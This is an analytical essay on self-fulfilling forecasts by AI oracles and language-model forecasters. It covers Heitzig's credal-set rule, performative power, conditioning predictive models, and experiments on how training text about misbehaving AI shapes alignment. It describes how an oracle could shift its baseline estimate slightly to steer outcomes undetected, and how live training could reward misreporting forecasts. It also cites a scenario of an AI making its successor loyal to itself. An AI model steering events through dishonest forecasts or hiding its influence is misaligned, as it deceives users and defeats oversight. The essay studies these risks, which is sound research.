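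A weaker result, which does not depend on the assumption about *C*, is that a Predictor trained until it matched its target exactly would behave as safely as the target. But real training stops earlier, and the theorem was meant to cover the imperfect Predictors that people would use. For now, the bound is mainly useful for identifying two numbers that researchers need to estimate, and nobody has estimated either yet.

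### Heitzig's objection to discretion

Heitzig accepts that an oracle will influence events and wants to remove only its freedom to choose among self-consistent answers. The oracle therefore reports a credal set (a set of probabilities) determined by a rule fixed in advance.

It is not enough for the real probability to lie inside the set once people have read it. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement but is useless. In the startup case, where forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct, the sets containing only 0.1 and only 0.9 also meet it. Neither contains the other, so there is no smallest correct set, and the oracle would again have to choose.

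Heitzig's stronger requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. An investor who reads "between 0.1 and 0.9" may decide to act as if the answer were 0.9, and nothing in the answer tells her not to. Let *f*(*C*) be the real probability after the oracle announces the set *C*. The requirement is

*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ is any part of *C*}.

So whichever part of the answer readers adopt, the resulting probability is in the answer, and every probability in the answer results from readers adopting some part of it. One such part is the empty set, which represents giving no answer, so the baseline always belongs to *C*.

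A smallest set of this kind always exists. Write *F*(*C*) for the right-hand side of the equation. A larger set has more parts, so *F* never shrinks when *C* grows, and this is enough for the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered collections. The proof takes four steps:

1. Call a set *closed under reactions* if *F*(*C*) lies inside *C*. The set of all probabilities is one example, so there is at least one.
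2. Let *K* be the overlap of all such sets. *K* lies inside each of them, so *F*(*K*) does too, and therefore *F*(*K*) lies inside *K*.
3. Applying *F* again shows that *F*(*K*) is also closed under reactions. *K* lies inside every such set, so it lies inside *F*(*K*), and the two must be equal.
4. Any other set that meets the requirement is closed under reactions, so it contains *K*.

The oracle's answer is *K*, the least fixed point. The oracle builds it by starting with the baseline, adding the reaction to announcing the baseline, then adding the reactions to every combination of those two numbers, and so on. The list may approach a limit without reaching it, so Heitzig includes such limits in the answer. If nobody reacts to forecasts, the answer is a single probability.

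### The answer in the small example

The resulting set can have gaps. If people in the small example reacted only to the highest number in the answer, the oracle would report 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on up to 0.4. Heitzig therefore also considers oracles that can report only unbroken intervals.

The interval is easy to find under two conditions. The reaction to single numbers must be continuous and never fall as the number rises, and the reaction to a range must lie between the lowest and highest reactions to the numbers in it. The interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated announcements, starting at the baseline, would reach. In the small example, the baseline is 0.3 and the announcements rise to 0.4, so the oracle answers "between 0.3 and 0.4".

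If readers adopt 0.3, the probability becomes 0.35. If they adopt 0.4, it becomes 0.4, and if they all take the midpoint, it becomes 0.375. All of these lie inside the range. But once anyone has read the answer, the probability is at least 0.35, so values in the lower half of the range are no longer possible. The range includes them because the oracle counts silence as one of the possible readings. Heitzig objects to counterfactual oracles because they describe a world in which nobody reads the answer, and this range partly has the same fault.

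Silence is needed as a baseline to break the tie in the startup case. Without it, the single number 0.4 would pass in the small example, which seems an improvement, but in the startup case 0.1 and 0.9 would again both pass, and neither would be the smallest set.

### The startup and the hospital

The startup's chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, and successive announcements starting from 0.4 fall to 0.1. If the oracle may report only intervals, it answers 0.1 to 0.4. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9 are just as self-consistent, but the interval excludes them because announcements that start from the baseline of 0.4 don't reach them.

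Heitzig also describes a more even-handed rule, which gives the smallest set containing the baseline and every self-consistent number, here 0.1 to 0.9. Neither rule leaves the oracle any choice. In Heitzig's example, the founder reacts to the middle of the range, and a wide range pulls the chance of success back towards 40%. An answer of 0.1 to 0.4 lowers that chance to about 22%, while 0.1 to 0.9 leaves it at about 41%. The choice of rule therefore changes the company's chance of success by nearly 19 percentage points, even though whoever made it may have done so years earlier without considering startups.

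The approach does better in Hudson's hospital. If the doctors again withhold the extra care when they see no prediction, the baseline risk is 90%. Announcing 90% lowers the risk to 20%, and announcing 20% raises it back to 90%. If doctors who see both numbers either give the care or withhold it, the smallest answer is the pair "20% or 90%". With a note saying which number goes with the care, this would tell the doctors what they need to know. The proof works here because it doesn't require the reaction to be continuous. An oracle restricted to intervals would have to answer "20% to 90%", which is much less helpful.

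### Can people use a range?

The width of the interval depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. For an AI capability, the earlier rough estimate for investors suggests a width of no more than a point or two, far less than a forecaster's ordinary uncertainty about AI. The interval is wide when people follow the oracle closely, which is also when a single number would give the oracle the most power over events. The width is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't help an investor decide whether to fund the startup.

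Some decisions need only one end of the range. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could release an answer only if the highest probability of harm in the range is within its limit, and otherwise refuse or pass the question to a person. If the limit is 5% and the range is 2% to 8%, the guardrail would refuse or pass the question on.

Heitzig's range would be just as wide if the oracle knew the reaction function perfectly, so it doesn't measure the oracle's competence. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Scientist AI would report how far it trusts each of its own probabilities, which is a different kind of uncertainty. A real oracle would have to allow for both.

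Heitzig's approach keeps the answer correct even if readers act on only one end of the range. But if investors read "0.1 to 0.9", the company will do well if they all act on the top figure and badly if they all act on the bottom one. A newspaper that puts one end in its headline then has much of the influence over the outcome that the oracle would have had by giving a single number. This may be an improvement, since people can argue with a newspaper, but not if another AI system writes the summary that most investors read.

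### Reactions that nobody has observed

To find its answer, the oracle needs to know how people would react to answers it will never give. With probabilities in whole percentage points, there are 101 single numbers, 5,151 intervals and about 2.5 × 10^30 sets. Under Heitzig's conditions for intervals, the oracle needs to know only the reactions to the 101 single numbers and to silence, but the outcome of only one announcement can be observed for each question. Heitzig lists learning the other reactions as an open problem, and Fornasiere and colleagues also describe the "if you were to output *q*" questions that the Scientist AI needs as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases to the training data in which predictions affect outcomes, though people may react differently to a forecast about AGI.

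In the small example, overestimating the reaction does less harm than underestimating it. Suppose the oracle has the correct baseline of 0.3 and fixed part of 0.2 but has to estimate the slope, which is really 0.5. If its estimate is 0.6, it reports 0.3 to 0.5, and the real probability will be between 0.35 and 0.45, which is still inside that range. If its estimate is 0.3, it reports about 0.29 to 0.3, and the real probability is at least 0.34, which is above the range.

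In the startup case, a small error can reverse the answer. Suppose Heitzig's conditions hold and the oracle estimates the baseline at 0.79. With repeated announcements, the forecast falls from there, so the oracle reports a range of 0.1 to 0.79. If it estimates the baseline at 0.81, the forecast rises instead, and it reports 0.81 to 0.9. An oracle that preferred one of these futures could bring it about by shifting its baseline estimate by 0.02. If the oracle always answers, nobody would detect the shift, because nobody would see what happens when it stays silent.

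This seems the most serious difficulty with the proposal. The rule removes discretion from the choice of answer only if its input estimates are honest, and it can't ensure that they are. Heitzig sees the work as a complement to the Scientist AI for roughly this reason. The Predictor would estimate the reactions, with no reward for what follows, and the Scaffold would apply the rule. The two proposals don't quite fit together yet, because Bengio and colleagues' Scaffold releases one number and Heitzig's rule produces a set.

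Someone must also choose the rule, including whether to allow sets with gaps and whether to include every self-consistent number. People can make that choice in public before they know which questions will come up. This is an advantage over letting a trained network choose case by case, though it didn't prevent the startup from losing nearly half its chance of success.

### Four answers to the same question

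The designs disagree even about the small example, where there is only one fixed point.

| Answer | How an oracle arrives at it | Probability once people have read it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | it minimizes its error and counts its own influence | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | it answers as if nobody would read it | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | it looks for a number that stays correct | 0.40 | 0.24 |
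| 0.3 to 0.4 | it reports Heitzig's smallest interval | 0.35 to 0.40 | none, since it isn't one number |

The answer with the lowest error, 0, is the least useful, because a reader who believed it would make no plans for a capability that has a one in five chance of arriving. A reader who has to plan around the date needs 0.4, which a Scientist AI would release if the Predictor estimated the reaction correctly and the guardrail allowed it. Someone deciding whether to publish a forecast at all is better served by 0.3, because it is the capability's chance of arriving if no forecast is published.

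The interval contains both of those numbers, but the reader can't tell which is which. It would be more informative to write "It would have been 0.3 if nobody had published this, and it is 0.4 now", at least for a reaction with one fixed point. For the startup, the same format would give "40% without this forecast and 10% with it". If investors acted on the 10%, the company's chance would fall below the 22% it had under the range of 0.1 to 0.4.

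## Language models as forecasters

In late 2026, people who want a machine's forecast ask a language model, often one that a forecasting company has equipped with search tools, rather than a counterfactual oracle or a Scientist AI. A language model would learn to steer events only if its training rewarded influence, and it could have little effect on them unless many people acted on its answers.

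### How accurate AI forecasters are

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as skilled people on ordinary questions about politics, economics and other current events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. That gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), and it is down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Most bots are much worse than the best ones, since a team of all 274 finished about 12 points behind the professionals.

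In a separate Metaculus contest, a bot was leading on August 20 and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

Results are similar on ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. Perfect foresight would score 100, and answering 50% to everything would score 50. These scores correspond to squared errors of about 0.097 for both superforecasters and the best AI systems, and about 0.138 for ordinary people.

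The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones, which weakens the comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for difficulty, but its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus contest doesn't have this problem.

Some of the models' accuracy may come from copying market prices. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench lets systems see the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts. But Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they had received, and that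 none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Even the superforecasters' median forecast came close to the market price but did not beat it.

A system that repeats a market price has little influence of its own, because traders have already seen the price. But if traders start to copy the system in turn, a wrong price could last longer.

To steer, a system has to know what would happen after each answer it might give, and AI forecasters seem to be weaker at this kind of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails the top superforecasters.

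Questions about causes are harder still, because a bad economy might cause both a Democratic win in the election and the crash. The institute is testing AI on these questions with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

Language models are also weak at forecasting AI progress. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance this summer that AI would solve a Millennium Problem in 2026, but OpenAI announced a solution in September. An AI forecaster that does well on elections may therefore forecast AI timelines poorly.

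### Training on questions with known answers

Much of the accuracy comes from what developers build around a model. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July, uses language models to break a question into smaller ones, search for recent information and discard what is irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Other companies also train their own models.

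One way to train a forecaster is reinforcement learning on questions that have already been settled. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues did this in 2025 with a fairly small model and questions from a prediction market, and roughly matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1. The method works like this:

1. Take a question whose answer is known, and hide all information from after the date when someone asked it.
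2. Have the model reason about the question several times and give a probability each time.
3. Score each probability against the recorded outcome, for example by squared error.
4. Adjust the model so that the reasoning behind the better scores becomes more likely.

When a language model is trained on questions about past events, its answers can't change the outcomes used to score them. If a capability did arrive by the given date, an answer of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 and an answer of 0.4 has a squared error of 0.36. Over many past questions where the event happened 30% of the time, the model does best by answering 0.3. The slope of the reaction function is therefore zero during training, even if it becomes large after release.

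*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes ex-ante optimisation, which fits a model to existing data, from ex-post optimisation, where a firm chooses a model by what happens after deployment, for instance in a randomised test on its users. Only ex-post optimisation can reward a model for making people more predictable.

A developer could move from the first to the second without intending to. The table shows the answer each method would tend towards in the small example.

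| Method | Answer |
|---|---|
| Training on past questions for which nobody had published a forecast | 0.3 |
| Retraining after each release on the outcomes that followed | 0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on live questions, scored after people have read the answers | 0 |
| Keeping whichever version has the best live record | towards 0 |

The second row is ordinary retraining, which moves the answer to the fixed point without rewarding any version for misreporting. (This assumes that developers treat the outcomes as fixed data. If they instead reinforce the particular answers that scored well after release, they are using the method in the third row.)

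Something similar can happen outside forecasting, when language models help generate or select their own later training data. Gao and colleagues apply the mathematics of performative prediction to this case.

The last row is the easiest to reach by accident, because a company can enter several versions on a leaderboard and will naturally keep the best. Torchcast, another forecasting company, had three entries at the top of ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July. Suppose a company tests two versions on 300 live questions each, about as many as the 297 that Metaculus scored in its spring tournament. If people react as they do in the small example, a version that always answers 0.4 has an expected error of 0.24 and one that always answers 0 has an expected error of 0.20, so the second will have the better record about 95% of the time.

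That advantage of 0.04 is about as large as the gap between ordinary people and superforecasters on ForecastBench, so if reactions are strong, influence could help a forecaster as much as skill. If reactions are as weak as the rough estimate for investors, the advantage almost disappears, and the company would be about equally likely to choose an honest version or a steering one.

LawZero's consequence-invariant training would rule out the third and fourth methods. But a tournament bot has very little influence on an election or an interest rate, so choosing bots this way is probably harmless for now.

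### Measuring the power to shift behaviour

Hardt and colleagues proposed performative power as a measure of how much a firm could gain from steering people's behaviour. It is the largest average change in behaviour that the firm could cause by switching to a different prediction rule or other algorithm. Let *z*(*u*) be what person *u* does now and *z*_f(*u*) what they would do if the firm switched to *f*. The effect of *f* is the expected distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*_f(*u*), averaged over everyone, and performative power is the largest effect of any available *f*.

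If the forecaster in the small example announces 0.3, the event has a probability of 0.35. She could change this most by announcing 1, which would raise it to 0.70, so her power is the difference, 0.35. With a slope of 0.015, her power would be about 0.01.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can do only slightly better than it would by learning from past data. In a simple market model, they also find that a monopoly can have a lot of performative power, that tailoring predictions to individuals increases this power, and that two firms with interchangeable services may have none.

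A practical advantage of the measure is that an outsider can estimate it without knowing how the algorithm works. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did so for search engines in *An engine not a camera*. Their question came from a 2017 case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, partly by moving rival services down the search results. They asked how many clicks a website loses when that happens.

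Researchers built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the user saw them. It swapped the first result with the second, swapped the first with the third, or left the order alone. More than 80 people used it for their everyday searches over five months, making about 57,000 queries. Because the order was random, any difference in clicks must come from a result's position, not its quality.

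On Google, the top result lost 42% of its clicks when it moved down one place and more than half when it moved down two. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, on searches where Google would normally show them, the loss was 66%. The effect on Bing seemed larger, but participants used Bing too little for a precise estimate.

These numbers can't serve as the slope for AI timelines, since clicking on a poor link wastes a few seconds, while building a data centre because of a poor forecast costs billions. They do apply quite directly to which forecast people read, because whoever orders the search results largely decides which one most people open. Someone who searches for the date of AGI could find the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect it within a few years, or an expert panel with a median of 2050.

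### One model with millions of readers

A chat assistant may influence readers more than a search engine does, because it usually gives one answer instead of a list. It can also explain its answer and adapt the explanation to the reader. When its developer changes the model, the answer can change for millions of people at once.

A small example shows why the number of readers matters. Suppose the probability of the event is 0.2 plus half the average forecast people have read. Some share of them get their forecast from one AI model, and the rest read forecasters who announce 0.4.

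| Share of readers who ask the model | Its best-scoring answer | Real probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.22 |

The incentive to misreport is small until the model has well over half the readers, and then it grows quickly. As the model's share rises, the event follows its answer more closely, so the model is penalized less for a wrong answer. Competition between models would help only if their answers differed. If three companies' models learned from the same web pages and copied the same market price, readers would in effect be consulting a single forecaster.

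Live AI forecasts already reach the public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the probabilities and reasoning of three companies' AI forecasters beside those of human experts. Readers of that page can compare the forecasts, which people who ask a chatbot usually don't do.

Harford also worries that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems behind these forecasts. He quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only way to be certain where a person will be tomorrow is to make them go there. A company could do this by choosing the system's answers, even if the AI itself had no goal of influencing people.

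### Asking for a page from the future

A user can also get a forecast from a language model by having it continue a document dated in the future, such as a newspaper page from June 2028, instead of asking it for a probability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* examines this use, in which the model remains a pure predictor of text.

The paper compares the training data to pictures from a set of cameras. Things happen in the world, people write about some of them, and programs collect some of the writing. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer much about the world that produced the text. A prompt acts as one more observation. The model infers what sort of world would contain such a page and predicts the rest of the page from that.

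This is called conditioning, and it is limited because a prompt is evidence only that certain text exists, not that the text is true. If a model was trained before June 2028, every page in its training data with that date was fiction, a forecast or a mistake, so the model may continue a prompt with that date as a story.

Conditioning also changes what the model infers about the past. In the paper's example, if we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that it was already there yesterday. A prompt that reports the arrival of AGI in 2027 will make a good predictor infer that AI was further ahead in 2026 than people realised. The resulting page may be a sensible guess given the prompt but still mislead readers about the actual world.

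One hazard is that a language model may predict what another AI would write. This can happen even when a user asks the model to assume that people ignore its answer. Suppose AI systems write a tenth of next year's papers on a subject, and that an AI's paper is 20 times as likely as a person's to contain a major discovery. If a user asks for a paper containing a major discovery, a good predictor will be about 69% confident that an AI wrote it. If that AI would have deceived its readers, an accurate prediction of its paper will deceive them too. The hazard grows as users ask for more impressive work.

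Self-fulfilling answers are the other hazard. If investors will read the page for June 2028 and act on it, either a page reporting a triumph or one reporting a collapse could come true, like the rival forecasts for Heitzig's startup. The paper assumes a predictor that picks each output because it is the most likely one, and never to make later predictions easier. Under that assumption, nothing biases the predictor toward the collapse, but it still has to output one of the two pages.

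Most AI forecasters today avoid much of this because they work from current news and give a probability. But their reasoning is still text generated by a model, so users have to trust that it resembles an honest person's reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues were also unsure how well their account applies to models trained with reinforcement learning, which include all the main chat assistants.

### Forecasts as training text

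Forecasts about AI can also affect AI without persuading investors or engineers. Developers train language models on internet text, which includes many predictions that AI will deceive people and seize power. A model that learns how an AI behaves from these predictions might behave that way itself.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, such as news articles and science fiction. These documents showed AIs facing a high-stakes choice, and the AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well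 in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations based on writing about AI safety, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. One situation comes from the passage in *AI 2027* where an AI works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered the situations from articles but not those from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

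| Training text | Situations from articles | Situations from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to situations they didn't cover. The evidence that gloomy text makes models worse is much weaker. Extra documents about bad behaviour added six points in one column of results and nothing in the other, and guessing would give 50%. Removing discussion of AI helped, but the filter removed about 9% of the training data, so the models differed in more than their exposure to warnings. Tice and colleagues also couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

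All four models then went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra examples of good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps it had learned to recognise bad behaviour, which made the later training more effective.

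In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, and the effect mostly disappeared. After the main training, one version of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, with no safety training.

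The three versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the two trained on documents did about equally well, and both matched or outperformed the third. When the models carried out tasks as agents, there was no significant difference on average. OpenAI reproduced the original effect but found that it didn't extend to the situations that matter most. The documents may mainly have taught the models to recognise questions of good and bad behaviour, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly.

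Training text can still affect how a model behaves. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discuss the rules a model is meant to follow, then trained them to behave well. Models given the same later training could adopt different values, depending on which rules the documents described. The method also substantially reduced misbehaviour by AI agents. Text that explains how a model should behave, followed by training that builds on it, may work better than stories alone.

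All these experiments are about how a model behaves rather than what it can do. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, extra documents about good behaviour lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points. OpenAI's three versions didn't differ significantly in ability. A prediction that AI will lie to its developers might therefore become slightly self-fulfilling through training text, but there is no evidence that training a model on "AI will write all software by 2028" makes it better at writing software.

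Timeline forecasts in a model's training text probably affect the timelines it outputs. If thousands of web pages give 2028 as the date of AGI, a chatbot may well output a date near 2028 when someone asks. A person who has read one of those pages and then checks the date with the chatbot could easily mistake the answer for independent confirmation.
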